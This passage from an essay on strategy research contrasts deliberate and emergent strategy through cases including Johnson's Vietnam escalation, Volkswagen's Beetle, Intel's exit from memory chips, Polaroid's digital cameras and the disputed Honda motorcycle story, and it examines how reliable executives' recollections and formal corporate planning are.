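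In Mintzberg's terms, the plan to advise went unrealized and a strategy of fighting emerged in its place. But the government did send the advisers, so a researcher who counted arrivals would have recorded the plan as carried out. The plan's realization rate could be high or close to zero, depending on whether the researcher defined the intended action as sending advisers or keeping them out of combat.

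In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent ground troops to fight in the South. The number of American troops there rose from about 23,000 at the start of the year to about 184,000 at the end. Johnson wanted to make North Vietnam give up its war in the South. The escalation failed to do that, but Mintzberg still treated it as a deliberate strategy because the government carried out what it intended.

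"Deliberate" describes Johnson's 1965 decision to escalate in Vietnam better than it describes the eventual size of the war. By 1968, more than half a million American troops were there, and it is doubtful that he intended a war of that size from the start. Commanders had asked for more troops each time the previous increase failed to produce a result, and each increase made withdrawal more embarrassing.

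Public statements were also a poor guide to the government's intentions. During his election campaign in October 1964, Johnson told voters that he would not send Americans to do the fighting that Asians should do for themselves. The first American ground combat units landed less than five months later. Historians still disagree about when he made up his mind, so it is unclear whether the promise was a lie or an intention he later abandoned. The Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history that became public in 1971, give researchers dated evidence of private discussions. The government's later actions look more deliberate when compared with those documents than with the campaign speech.

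### Volkswagen and the momentum of one design

Mintzberg's other early history covered Volkswagen from the car's origins under the Nazi government to the early 1970s. British occupation officials restarted the damaged factory in 1945 and appointed Heinrich Nordhoff as managing director before handing the factory back to German control. For the next two decades, Nordhoff built the company around one small car, the Beetle. Volkswagen improved the car's parts, sold it abroad and trained dealers to service it, but kept its basic shape and air-cooled rear engine.

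*Patterns in Strategy Formation* describes strategy as an interplay between a changing environment and "bureaucratic momentum", with leaders mediating between them. Momentum means an organization's tendency to keep doing what its people and equipment are already set up to do. At Volkswagen, the machine tools made Beetle parts and the mechanics knew how to repair the car. The longer the company produced the Beetle, the more efficiently it could do so. This was an advantage for many years, but it also made any new design look expensive by comparison.

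Volkswagen's reliance on the Beetle became a problem in the 1960s as buyers turned to larger and more modern cars. The company brought out bigger models but kept the air-cooled engine at the back. In the mid-1960s it bought Auto Union, whose cars had front-wheel drive. Volkswagen's head, Heinrich Nordhoff, wanted to build Beetles in Auto Union's factory and forbade its engineers to develop new models. Their chief, Ludwig Kraus, secretly designed one and then persuaded Nordhoff to let him produce it as the Audi 100. Volkswagen later drew on Audi's engineering for its own new range, including the Passat in 1973 and the Golf in 1974, both with water-cooled engines at the front.

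Volkswagen's history also shows why it is hard to judge how much a company's plans help outsiders predict what it will do. Between 1948 and 1972, a forecaster who expected the company to keep relying on the Beetle would have been right almost every year without reading any of its plans. The forecaster needed help only at the end of the period, when past behaviour stopped being a good guide. A study that averages over all the years may find that official statements barely improve predictions, even if one of them gave early warning of the change that mattered most.

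### Strategic drift

Momentum depends on managers' shared assumptions about their business as well as on machinery and contracts. Gerry Johnson, a British management scholar, argued in *Rethinking Incrementalism* (1988) that these assumptions, which he called the organization's paradigm, affect how managers interpret new evidence. When the paradigm changes more slowly than the environment, the result is strategic drift, a growing mismatch between the organization's strategy and its surroundings.

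The managers of a hypothetical furniture chain believe that people buy from it for its large shops and expert sales staff. Sales begin to fall as customers buy online. The managers first conclude that the shops are badly run, so they retrain the staff and cut costs. When sales keep falling, they open larger shops in better locations and start a small website that lists their locations. Each change responds to real evidence, but the managers interpret all of it on the assumption that furniture buyers want to visit a shop. They start to question this only when the chain is close to bankruptcy, and by then they may not have the money to change.

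Johnson's argument is partly a reply to Quinn, who believed that good managers could experiment and learn by taking small steps. Managers learn little from small steps if they read every result as support for the same assumption.

A drifting organization may follow its plans closely. The furniture chain, for example, could open every shop it announces while losing customers. A stated plan can therefore predict a company's actions very well for years without predicting the crisis that will make the company abandon it. An investor would be wrong to treat such a company's record of keeping promises as a sign of health.

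The main weakness of the idea is that drift is much easier to see afterwards. If customers had returned to the furniture chain's shops, the same managers would look steadfast, and nobody would talk about drift. To test for drift fairly, researchers have to measure the mismatch before they know the outcome, using evidence from outside the company such as customers' choices, and include companies that had the same mismatch but recovered without changing their assumptions.

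Volkswagen responded to new demand with larger cars but kept its old rear-engined design. This looks like drift by managers who could not see the need for change, though they may have seen it and delayed because they judged that replacing a whole production system was too expensive. A researcher could not tell which from the cars alone and would need records of what the managers discussed at the time.

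### Intel's exit from memory chips

At Intel, the American chip maker, production changed before top managers' beliefs about the business did. Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) reconstructs the company's exit from the memory business. Intel's founders set it up in 1968 to make memory chips for computers, and in the early 1970s it was the leading producer of one type, DRAM. It developed its first microprocessor almost as a sideline, for a Japanese calculator company. Top managers still thought of Intel as a memory company into the 1980s.

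Intel made both products on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and its factories could process only a limited number. Intel's rule was to give capacity to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer. Planners and finance staff applied it regularly without having to decide what kind of company Intel should be.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of such a rule. A factory can process 1,000 wafers a month, and each wafer of microprocessors earns $5,000 while each wafer of memory chips earns $2,000. If customers want 300 wafers of microprocessors, the planners meet that demand first and leave 700 wafers for memory. If demand for microprocessors rises to 900 wafers, memory gets only 100, so its share of production falls from 70% to 10% although nobody has proposed leaving the memory business.

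As Japanese manufacturers drove down the price of DRAM, Intel's margins on memory fell, and its manufacturing capacity moved to microprocessors and other more profitable chips. But top managers kept spending heavily on memory research, partly because they believed it advanced the manufacturing technology for all of Intel's products. By 1984, Intel had a very small share of the DRAM market.

Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled that in 1985 he asked Gordon Moore, its chief executive, what a successor would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the successor would get Intel out of memory chips. Intel left the DRAM business that year. Grove's account may have become neater with retelling, but the argument does not depend on it, because Intel had already shifted production away from memory chips before the official decision.

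Burgelman's earlier work, as Mirabeau and colleagues summarize it, distinguishes induced actions, which respond to what top managers intend, from autonomous actions, which diverge from it. Intel's allocation of capacity does not fit neatly into either category. Planners were following an official rule that top managers had approved, but following it moved the company away from its official strategy, which those managers had not intended.

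Intel's rule for allocating capacity would have been more useful for predicting its actions in 1982 than a speech about the company's future in memory chips. An outsider with the rule, the margins and a demand forecast could have worked out roughly where capacity would go. But companies seldom publish such rules or detailed margins, so the outsider might have had to infer the shift from sales figures, which would have shown it later.

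The rule helped Intel because microprocessors happened to be both more profitable at the time and more important later. It would not lead to good strategic choices in general, because it favoured products that were already profitable. It could just as easily have held back a new product that needed several years to earn a good margin.

### Polaroid's digital cameras

At Polaroid, the same preference for high margins worked against digital photography. The company sold instant cameras cheaply and made most of its profit on film. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti found in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000) that top managers supported research into digital imaging but still believed Polaroid should make its money from film and other supplies that customers had to keep buying.

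By 1992, Polaroid's engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera, but the company did not bring one to market until 1996, when it already had many competitors. A digital camera needs no film, so Polaroid would have had to make a profit on the camera itself. Managers compared the camera's expected margin with the much higher margin on instant film and saw little reason to change. They also believed that customers would always want a printed photograph. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

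Polaroid shows a limit of the advice that outsiders should look for early commitments, such as a new laboratory, when leaders are vague about their goals. The company committed heavily to digital research, and an outsider who knew this might have expected a digital camera business to follow. That business did not follow, even though the research produced the technology. It would have helped to consider whether the new product could make money in the way Polaroid's managers thought it should.

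Tripsas and Gavetti attributed Polaroid's delay in releasing a digital camera to senior managers' beliefs, because the company had the technical skill. This explanation of the delay is convincing, since Polaroid had a prototype years before it released a product. It is less clear that different beliefs would have saved the company, because many manufacturers that committed to digital cameras later lost most of the market to mobile phones.

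Intel's success and Polaroid's failure also depended on how their new products fit their existing businesses, not only on how much freedom top managers gave middle managers. Microprocessors let Intel keep selling chips at a good margin to electronic equipment makers, while digital cameras threatened the way Polaroid made its money. If microprocessors had been less profitable than memory, Intel's planners would have given them less capacity, and its history might have looked more like Polaroid's.

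### How far the histories generalize

Histories like these are good at showing the order of events. At Intel, production shifted before the formal exit, so the change can't have begun with top managers choosing a new strategy that planners then carried out. Such histories can also trace, step by step, how a rule about wafers led to a change in the whole business.

Histories of single organizations cannot show how common a mechanism is. Mintzberg's eleven cases were far from a random sample. Several of the organizations had their headquarters in Montreal, close to the researchers, and nearly all had lasted for decades and kept useful records. Even if the sample had been random and all eleven organizations had some emergent strategy, the share of all organizations that have some could be as low as 76% at the usual 95% level of confidence. "Some emergent strategy" is also an easy test to meet,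 since one unplanned pattern in forty years would be enough.

Intel and Polaroid are even less suitable for estimating frequencies, since researchers and teachers find them interesting partly because of their outcomes. A company whose capacity rule made it drop a business that later recovered would be evidence against the rule, but historians may never have studied such a company.

Estimates of how much an organization planned also depend on the level of detail studied. Mintzberg and Jan Rose followed McGill University for a century and a half and found that it was stable overall while its details kept changing. A researcher who looked at its general mission would find one strategy lasting for generations, while one who followed individual courses and research projects would find constant change, most of it begun by professors. Both could be right, but their estimates would be very different.

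Other researchers have also used Mintzberg's framework, which helps show how much the findings depend on who applies it. In *Mintzberg's Emergent and Deliberate Strategies*, Kipping and Cailluet (2010) followed the European business of Alcan, a Canadian aluminium producer, from 1928, when Alcan separated from the American company Alcoa, to 2007, when the mining company Rio Tinto bought Alcan. They found that Alcan gradually moved from emergent to more deliberate strategies as it became more centralized, although outside forces still influenced its decisions.

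This suggests that outsiders can rely more on what headquarters says when headquarters has more control. But a centralized company also writes and keeps more plans at head office, so part of the change may reflect which documents are in the archive. Kipping and Cailluet describe emergent strategies as those that arise largely in response to external forces, while Mintzberg and Waters define them by the absence of prior intention. If Alcan spent a year planning how to respond to a new tariff, its strategy would be emergent under the first definition and deliberate under the second. Kipping and Cailluet's findings are therefore not directly comparable with those from the Film Board.

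Long histories also miss short-lived strategies. Mirabeau and colleagues call a strategy "ephemeral" if people start it without direction from the top and it disappears before it becomes a lasting pattern. Such projects leave few records and involve few people. Top managers may never have heard of them, and those who have may prefer not to discuss them because they look like failures. Managers may also confuse the company's present strategy with the one it had when a project began.

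As a remedy, Mirabeau and colleagues propose tracking statements and actions separately. The researcher first records the strategic priorities managers stated at each date, then lists the organization's projects, including short-lived ones, and compares each project with the priorities in force when it started. The researcher must still judge which projects are strategic and which of those fit a stated priority, but can use the dated list of priorities to count how many led to lasting action.

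## Looking back: the Honda case and the reliability of executives' accounts

When researchers can't find a dated plan, they often ask the people involved what they had intended. The best-known dispute over such recollections concerns Honda, which began selling motorcycles in the United States in 1959 and five years later made half of those sold there. Consultants, academics and Honda's managers disagree about how much of this growth the company planned. The dispute matters beyond Honda because much of the evidence for emergent strategy, including Quinn's, comes from executives describing the past.

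### What nobody disputes

Honda was already Japan's leading motorcycle maker when it launched the Super Cub in 1958, a small machine with a quiet 50cc engine that almost anyone could ride. In June 1959 it set up a subsidiary in Los Angeles under Kihachiro Kawashima, a sales manager. The Japanese government restricted how much money he could take with him. Most American riders bought motorcycles of 500cc or more, and Honda's larger models, which were still small by American standards, sold slowly and then broke down. The Super Cub sold well. Honda began selling it in sporting-goods shops as well as through motorcycle dealers, and in 1963 it launched a large advertising campaign with the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda".

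According to Honda's own history of the subsidiary, Kawashima's team sold about 170 motorcycles in the last months of 1959, against a goal of 1,000 a month. They passed that goal in May 1961 and by December 1962 were selling more than 40,000 a year. The Super Cub was therefore a success before the famous campaign began.

### A report about costs

In 1975, the British government published a report it had commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American consultancy, on Britain's failing motorcycle industry. British makers' share of the American market had fallen from 11% to 1% in six years, and Honda alone had 43%. The consultants wanted to explain why Japanese motorcycles cost so much less to make.

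Their answer was scale. Large volumes paid for specialized machinery, and BCG also believed in an "experience curve", on which unit cost falls as a company's total past output grows. If each doubling of past output cuts unit cost by 20%, a company that has made eight times as many motorcycles as its rival is three doublings ahead and makes each one for about half as much (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Lower costs allow lower prices, which bring in more buyers and push costs down again.

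BCG had no figures for Honda's costs, so it used the fall in Honda's prices as a guide to them. This is risky because a company may sell at a loss to win customers, and BCG thought Honda had accepted losses for a time in Britain.

The BCG report is famous for explaining Honda's arrival in America as the result of a plan, but it barely covers that event. Mair (1999) compared seven interpretations of Honda in *Learning from Japan?* and found only two short passages on the subject in the report's 120 pages. In one, BCG wrote that the Japanese had built up huge volumes at home and used their low costs as a "springboard" into world markets. In the other, BCG credited Honda's advertising but held that its success depended ultimately on small machines that were fun, reliable and cheap. Neither passage describes a decision by anyone at Honda. Much of the detail that made the company look like a master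 planner came from a Harvard Business School teaching case based on the report.

### A story about mistakes

Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, went to Tokyo in the early 1980s to interview the Honda executives. In Pascale's 1984 article, Kawashima recalled that Honda had no definite strategy for entering the American market. The team divided its first stock equally among four models, including the Super Cub, and expected the larger models to sell best. When these broke down, the team turned to the Super Cub and to the unconventional shops that had been asking for it.

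Other writers have repeated the memorable details in Pascale's article ever since it was published. John Kay, a British economist who retold the story in 2004, writes that Soichiro Honda was confident in the larger motorcycles because their handlebars were shaped like the eyebrows of the Buddha. The managers rode Super Cubs around Los Angeles on errands, passers-by asked about them, and eventually a buyer from the retailer Sears got in touch. A student invented the "nicest people" slogan.

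Pascale concluded that Honda succeeded through miscalculation, luck and a willingness to learn. He accused Western consultants and academics of preferring tidy explanations in which a clever plan leads to a good result. Mintzberg, who had been looking for evidence of this kind, called Pascale's article perhaps the most influential ever published on management.

### Engines and ambition

Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad gave a third explanation in *Competing for the Future* (1994). They argued that successful small companies set goals far beyond their means and spend decades building a "core competence", a skill that supports many products and that competitors can't match. Honda's core competence was making engines. It learned to get a lot of power from a small, light motorcycle engine, then used that knowledge in cars, lawn mowers and generators.

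This explanation relies on inferring Honda's intention from the sequence of its products. In 1996 Pascale argued that Honda came to see small engines as a strength to exploit only after they had succeeded. Mair also doubts that engines explain as much as Hamel and Prahalad claim. Motorcycles and cars have always brought in more than 90% of Honda's sales, so Honda has made only one important transfer of its engine skill, from motorcycles to cars. Mazda, another Japanese car maker, also had a distinctive engine but did less well. In Japan, Honda had 9% of the market for four-wheeled vehicles in 1990, while Toyota, better known for its production methods than for engines, had 32%.

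### What the accounts dispute

The authors of these accounts had access to different things, and none had a full record of what Honda's managers expected in 1959.

| Source | Could establish | Could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, 1975 | Prices, market shares and production methods | Honda's costs, or what its managers had expected |
| Pascale, 1984 | What the managers remembered doing and thinking | Whether they would have said the same in 1959 |
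| Hamel and Prahalad, 1994 | Honda's products and results over several decades | Whether anyone had intended the sequence |
| Honda's own histories | Figures, internal reports and Kawashima's later memories | Anything that needs an independent witness |

The main dispute is over whether Honda expected the Super Cub to sell in America. The executives Pascale interviewed said it did not. But Mair cites Tetsuo Sakiya's history of the company, which says that Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, meant the Super Cub to be an important weapon in the United States from the start. Honda's *Cub Stories* gives both versions on one web page. It says that the Super Cub was not at first considered vital to the American venture, and a few paragraphs later that Fujisawa prepared for overseas expansion on the assumption that it would be a major hit.

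The closest thing to evidence from the time is an internal report by the American subsidiary, which Honda's *Cub Stories* quotes without a date. Its writer remarked that nobody had expected small motorcycles to sell well in such a large country, and that the Super Cub had been surprisingly well received. This supports Pascale's account, and the writer was on the spot. But the report is still a recollection, written months rather than decades after the event by someone who already knew that the Super Cub was selling.

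The first shipment was split equally between models, with Super Cubs making up a quarter of the stock, which also suggests that Honda didn't know what would sell and wanted to find out. Fujisawa would probably have sent more Super Cubs if he had thought they were his main weapon, and the company would hardly have spent scarce capital on so many if everyone had thought them unsaleable. Some later writers obscured this evidence by claiming that Honda brought Super Cubs over only for its staff to ride.

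Kawashima's own memories do not always match. He told Pascale that the team had hoped for about a tenth of the roughly 60,000 motorcycles America imported each year, or some 6,000. Honda's history gives a goal of 1,000 a month, twice as many. In Pascale's article, the subsidiary's managers were badly split over the "nicest people" slogan, and Kawashima, the president, preferred another agency's idea until the sales director prevailed. In Honda's history, Kawashima knew at once that the slogan would work.

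Accounts differ even on simple facts. In Kay's retelling, the larger motorcycles leaked oil, but according to Honda, their engines seized up and leaked no oil at all. Honda's own pages variously give the Super Cub's American price as $215, $250 and $295. These discrepancies matter little in themselves, but people who can't agree on a price are unlikely to remember exactly what they expected.

The evidence suggests that Honda's entry into America involved several strategies. The choice of country was deliberate. Kawashima had surveyed the United States and Southeast Asia and recommended Southeast Asia, where people needed motorcycles for transport, but Fujisawa overruled him because he believed that a product that succeeded in the United States would succeed anywhere. Fujisawa also insisted that Honda build its own sales network instead of using a trading company. Leading with the Super Cub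 was probably emergent for the team in Los Angeles, whatever Fujisawa had hoped in Tokyo. By the time Honda paid for its 1963 advertising campaign, it was also deliberately selling small motorcycles to ordinary families.

### The exchange of 1996

Mintzberg used Pascale's article against Ansoff, and in 1992 Michael Goold, who had co-written the BCG report, objected. The argument resumed in the *California Management Review* when *The “Honda Effect” Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) brought together old and new writings on the case.

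Goold defended BCG's report by arguing that the British government had wanted advice for an industry in crisis, so BCG had written for managers who had to decide what to do next. He accepted that it had not examined how Honda arrived at its strategy. He asked what Pascale and Mintzberg would have told the British companies. Their account of Honda seemed to imply that the companies should try some new models and learn from the results, which firms close to bankruptcy could not afford.

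Mintzberg replied that leaving out the history was the problem, because a manager who read the report would conclude that good strategies come from studying competitors in an office, and Honda would never have found its strategy that way. He added that the British industry kept shrinking after the report appeared. This is a poor argument, as Mair points out, because the industry was collapsing before BCG arrived and many other things affected it.

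Richard Rumelt, a strategy professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had written a teaching case based on the BCG report, but he now gave most of the credit to Honda's engineering. He wrote that he could teach a brilliant engine designer enough about strategy in a few days, but that years of work would not turn a strategy scholar into an engine designer. Goold doubted that this explanation was any more useful to the British, who may not have had such engineers. Pascale argued for flexible organizations and suggested that companies usually formalize a strategy after stumbling on it.

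Goold and Mintzberg were largely answering different questions. BCG wanted to know why Honda could undersell British companies in the early 1970s, and its answer could be right even if Honda had discovered its American customers by accident in 1960. Goold's defence therefore holds for most of the report, but it doesn't justify citing the report as evidence of what Honda intended. Mintzberg was also right that the history can matter to a manager, because a rival may spend its remaining money on analysis if it believes that analysis made Honda successful.

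### Every author's own Honda

Mair noticed that writers on strategy tended to find support in the Honda case for theories they already held. BCG found evidence for the importance of scale, and Mintzberg found evidence for the importance of learning.

The clearest example is a different episode, Honda's defeat of Yamaha in the Japanese motorcycle market in the early 1980s. Over eighteen months, Honda's share rose from 38% to 43% while Yamaha's fell from 37% to 23%. In 1985 James Abegglen and George Stalk, both linked to BCG, attributed this to massive price cuts, promotions, well-stocked dealers and many new models. In 1990, when BCG was advising clients to compete on speed, Stalk and Thomas Hout retold the story, focusing on the new models and mentioning the price cuts only in passing. A marketing textbook that cited this second version then stated that Honda had not cut its prices at all.

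Mair also objected that the theorists had left out Honda's failures. In 1966 the American craze for small motorcycles ended, and Honda's monthly sales there fell from about 20,000 to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000. The company recovered with larger motorcycles, the kind Kawashima's team had originally expected to sell. A historian who continued the account to 1970 instead of stopping in 1965 might therefore call the team's expectation premature rather than mistaken.

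Kay agreed with Mair and included himself among those who had read Honda through their own preconceptions. He thought that only the naive would believe either BCG's version or Pascale's, and that no true story existed. He concluded that a business with a distinctive capability can succeed by developing products that exploit it, which was also the theory of his own earlier book. Mair's reading reflected his preconceptions too. He concluded that Honda combined planning with learning, and he had been arguing for some years that Honda was particularly good at reconciling such opposites. But his version uses more of the facts, including the inconvenient ones.

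Kay's view that the debate is pointless goes too far. Luck's contribution may never be measurable, but shipping papers would show what Honda sent to Los Angeles, and its application to the Ministry of Finance might show what it said it would sell there. These are ordinary historical questions, but the writers who debated the case mostly relied on each other's summaries instead of such records.

### How well chief executives remember

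The Honda case cannot show how reliable executives' memories are in general, because nobody recorded what its managers expected beforehand. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, solved this problem by asking chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies and validating their reports. Two years later, he asked the same executives what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases, the second answer did not agree with the first.

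Two years is short compared with the roughly two decades between Honda's arrival in Los Angeles and Pascale's interviews. Golden also found that the errors seemed systematic, and suggested that they came from faulty memory or a wish to make past behaviour look good. The two causes are hard to separate, since people may remember a version of events because it flatters them.

Some of the disagreement may have had nothing to do with memory. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and argued that researchers can use recollections if their questions produce reliable answers. Suppose a questionnaire offers four types of strategy, and an executive picks the right one 80% of the time, whether describing the present or the past, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three. Two answers about the same year will then disagree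 about 35% of the time, even if the executive's memory hasn't faded. If executives were right only 61% of the time on each occasion, the disagreement would reach Golden's 58%.

The example overstates the accuracy of the executives' memories, because Golden had validated the first set of answers, which were presumably more accurate than the second. If the first answers were all correct, the executives misremembered their strategies 58% of the time. The true rate of faulty recollection in his study is probably between that and a much lower figure. Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that Miller and his colleagues had not fully represented important parts of his work. He also doubted that he had discouraged researchers from using recollections altogether, though they had perhaps become more careful.

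His result applies most directly to executives who classify a past strategy. Remembering an event is a different task. Kawashima is more likely to be right that he sent faulty motorcycles back to Japan than about what he had expected them to do, because other people saw the motorcycles go and the shipment would have left records. The dispute over Honda is mainly about his expectations, which left no such evidence.

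### Explaining good years and bad ones

Companies also explain their recent past every year, in the letter to shareholders at the front of the annual report. James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) studied 181 of these letters from American companies, covering either 1972, a good year for business, or 1974, a bad one. For each passage that explained a result, they recorded whether the cause lay inside or outside the company, whether it was likely to last and whether managers could control it. Companies were more likely to blame outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes for bad results than to credit such causes for good ones.

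Vanity could lead managers to credit themselves for success and blame outside events for failure, but so could honest reasoning. Managers plan for success, so when it comes they can point to something they did to achieve it. Failure more often involves something they had not expected, such as a rise in the price of oil. Bettman and Weitz tried to separate the two explanations and found that neither fitted all their results.

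Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer (1983) found the same tendency in letters from 81 companies. They also found that share prices tended to rise after letters in which companies took credit for good results. Investors may have believed the explanations, but a company with good reason to be confident might have written the same letter and seen its shares rise anyway.

Shareholder letters are weak evidence of what managers privately believe, because they are public and written to reassure investors. But a similar disagreement arose inside Honda when American sales collapsed in 1966. According to Honda's *Global Expansion of Business*, some of the staff responsible for sales in America blamed the state of society during the Vietnam War, which had taken away many of their young customers. Their superior, Fujisawa, who was responsible for the whole company, flew to Los Angeles, listened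 to them and suggested that Honda's products were losing their appeal. Executives evidently don't always blame outside causes, but it helps to know which part of the organization an explanation comes from.

### Making sense of what has already happened

Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, gave a more general reason to expect such errors. He used the word "sensemaking" for the way people come to understand confusing events well enough to go on acting. In his account, people can only make sense of what they have already done. They notice some of their actions and connect them into a story, which must be plausible but need not be accurate. Knowing how things turned out also influences which actions they notice.

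One of Weick's examples comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied jurors. They were supposed to establish the facts and then decide on a remedy. In practice, they seemed to choose the remedy first and then decide which of the competing claims to accept as facts that justified it. They would have sincerely described a more orderly process.

Retrospective rationalization is sensemaking that gives past action a purpose or plan it did not have at the time. For example, if Kawashima had included a few Super Cubs in his first shipment only to fill the space, he would still remember bringing them ten years later, when the Super Cub was a great success, but he might find it hard to believe that he had no other reason. He could add that Americans had money to spare and no cheap, friendly motorcycle to spend it on. All of that would be true, but it would sound like the reason for his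 decision when he had actually worked it out afterwards.

This is why researchers usually worry that executives will exaggerate their planning. The shareholder letters support that worry, at least for accounts of success. But through sensemaking, executives can also leave out a plan that did exist, because luck may be just as plausible an explanation and often makes a better story. Founders enjoy recalling how little they knew. A modest person may prefer crediting luck to boasting, and managers posted far from headquarters may honestly remember improvising because nobody told them what their superiors planned.

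Pascale's interviews are open to all of these distortions. The executives knew that the Super Cub had succeeded, which made everything they did before it look like a mistake. Kawashima had worked in Los Angeles, while Fujisawa, the man most likely to have had a larger plan, had been in Tokyo. The executives may also have had a political reason to play down any plan. In the early 1980s Harley-Davidson was asking the American government for protection against Japanese motorcycles, and it got a tariff in 1983. A Japanese manager would not have wanted to describe an organized campaign to capture the American market then. No evidence shows that this affected what they told Pascale, but it is as plausible a motive as the vanity that leads executives to claim foresight.

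Pascale also made the error easier to miss by presenting his interviews as the real story and BCG's version as an imposed one. Readers who had learned to distrust consultants' tidy explanations were less likely to doubt executives who had been there, because their account was full of blunders and so seemed candid.

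## Formal planning departments and the studies of whether planning pays

The Honda dispute lasted so long partly because nobody could produce a dated plan for the American market. Large American companies of the same period had many dated plans, because in the 1960s and 1970s they set up planning departments that recorded every year what each business intended to do and expected to earn. Armstrong (1983), in *Strategic Planning And Forecasting Fundamentals*, notes that organizations had planned by intuition for hundreds of years and that formal methods became popular only in the 1950s. If written plans guide action anywhere, they should have done so in these large companies.

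### One year in a planning system

Armstrong recommends a fixed order in which managers specify their objectives, then generate strategies, then evaluate them. Monitoring comes last, though a poor evaluation can send everyone back to look for new strategies. Companies turned this order into a calendar, which typically ran like this:

1. Early in the year, planners at headquarters forecast economic growth, inflation and sales in the company's main markets.
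2. Top managers used the forecasts to set goals for the whole company, such as 10% growth in earnings, and sent guidelines to the business units.
3. Each unit analysed its customers and competitors and wrote a plan, often for five years, that included the investment it wanted.
4. Top managers reviewed the plans with their planners, compared the requests for money and sent some plans back.
5. In the autumn, finance staff turned the first year of the approved plans into budgets, and top managers later judged the units' results against them.

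General Electric, which made products ranging from light bulbs to jet engines, was the model for many other companies. Around 1970 it regrouped its departments into some forty "strategic business units", each with its own markets and its own plan. To compare such different businesses, headquarters rated each unit's strength and its industry's attractiveness as high, medium or low, then placed the unit on a nine-cell grid. A strong unit in an attractive industry received money to grow, while a weak unit in an unattractive one had to supply cash to the others or risked being closed or sold.

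Reginald Jones, who became chief executive in 1972, tried to review all these plans in detail but found he could not understand forty businesses in any depth. In the late 1970s General Electric added a layer of executives above the units to share the work. As at the Film Board, the leaders' approval of a plan was weak evidence of what they themselves intended.

Many intentions get lost in the step from plan to budget. Suppose a dishwasher unit plans to launch a quieter model in three years and to spend $5 million a year on developing it. The first year's budget includes the money, but sales disappoint, and in September the unit's manager postpones half of the spending because her bonus depends on the year's profit. She has departed from the plan to meet the budget. An outsider trying to predict her decisions would learn more from the budget than from the plan.

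Mintzberg (1994), in *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning*, described the same step from the planner's side. Planners first make a broad vision specific, for example by turning the aim of capturing the market for a new technology into a target of a 35% share at the expensive end. They then work out the actions required, such as building four factories and hiring 200 workers. Finally, they change the budgets and performance controls to match, which he wrote requires them to cross "a kind of great divide" between strategy and routine.

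Annual planning also makes it harder to say what a company intended. A five-year plan written in 1970 covers 1971 to 1975, but the company writes a new plan every year, so by the start of 1975 it has revised its intentions for that year four times. A researcher may find a low realization rate when comparing the events of 1975 with the 1970 plan, and a high one when using the 1974 plan. The 1974 plan is the better forecast, but it comes too late for a supplier who had to decide in 1970 whether to build a factory.

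### Planning the American government

Robert McNamara brought a similar system into the Defense Department after he became its secretary in 1961. The Planning, Programming and Budgeting System grouped spending by purpose instead of by military service. The Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles and the Navy's missile submarines could all destroy targets in the Soviet Union, so analysts put them in one programme and compared what each would add for its cost. The department projected each programme's costs several years ahead and converted the first year's projection into a budget request.

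In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the system, but it worked much less well there. Several departments ran job-training schemes, for example, and none could set the government's training policy. Congress also kept allocating money by department, so officials had to translate each programme back into the old categories before requesting funds. Many agencies produced the required documents but negotiated their budgets much as before. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement for civilian agencies in 1971, but the Defense Department kept the system and revised it over the following decades.

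A plan is a better guide to action when the people who approve it also control the money. McNamara could at least settle a dispute between the Air Force and the Navy before the budget left his department. The head of a civilian agency had no such power over other agencies with the same purpose, let alone over congressional committees.

### Why companies cut their planning staff

The planners' forecasts worked best while growth was steady. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, and rose sharply again in 1979 and 1980. In *Strategy, structure and market turbulence*, Grant and Cibin (1996) studied eight of the ten largest oil companies and concluded that the two shocks turned a stable industry into a turbulent one and forced the companies to change their strategies, structures and management systems. The shocks also upset planning at companies that bought oil, because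 plans for large cars or new power stations depended on assumptions about fuel prices and demand that no longer held.

Managers who ran the businesses complained that planners at headquarters designed the forms, chose the forecasts and questioned the answers, while the managers remained responsible for the results. Some learned to write plans that would pass review and then ran their businesses as they thought best. By the early 1980s, executives were complaining that years of elaborate planning had changed little in their companies. Jack Welch, who took over General Electric in 1981, cut its planning staff heavily and relied more on direct discussion with the heads of its businesses.

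Companies were shrinking their head offices generally during and after the recession of the early 1980s, so the cuts do not prove that planning had failed. Thinkers50's *Mintzberg On Strategic Planning* cites US Planning Forum research in which only 25% of companies considered their planning effective. That figure measures satisfaction, and a company may be dissatisfied with a plan it carried out in full.

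### Three fallacies, and the planners' replies

Mintzberg traced the trouble with formal planning to three underlying assumptions, more than to bad forecasts or clumsy forms. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning*, he called them the fallacies of predetermination, detachment and formalization. The article based on the book calls the first "prediction".

According to Mintzberg, planners assume that the world will not change while they write the plan and will then follow the predicted course while others carry it out. He mocked Ansoff for defining a firm's planning horizon as the period it could forecast to within about 20%, because a firm cannot know beforehand how long that period is. He accepted that seasons and other repeated patterns are predictable, but thought it virtually impossible to forecast a new technology or a sudden price increase.

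The fallacy of detachment is the belief that managers can make strategy away from the work if their staff send them enough figures. Figures on sales and costs often arrive late, leave out whatever nobody can count and hide differences within the totals. A chief executive who read that sales rose 3% would not learn that the company's best customer had started testing a rival's product. A salesperson might know it from gossip, and Mintzberg cited research showing that effective managers depend heavily on such informal sources.

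The third, formalization, is the belief that a procedure can produce a new strategy. Mintzberg's counterexample is the Polaroid camera. In 1943 Edwin Land's three-year-old daughter asked why she couldn't immediately see the picture he had just taken of her, and within an hour he had conceived the instant camera. A planning diagram doesn't explain how he combined her question with his knowledge of chemistry and optics. But a founder's story about a flash of insight has the same weakness as IKEA's story about the table legs, and even if it is true, it shows only that some good strategies arise without a procedure.

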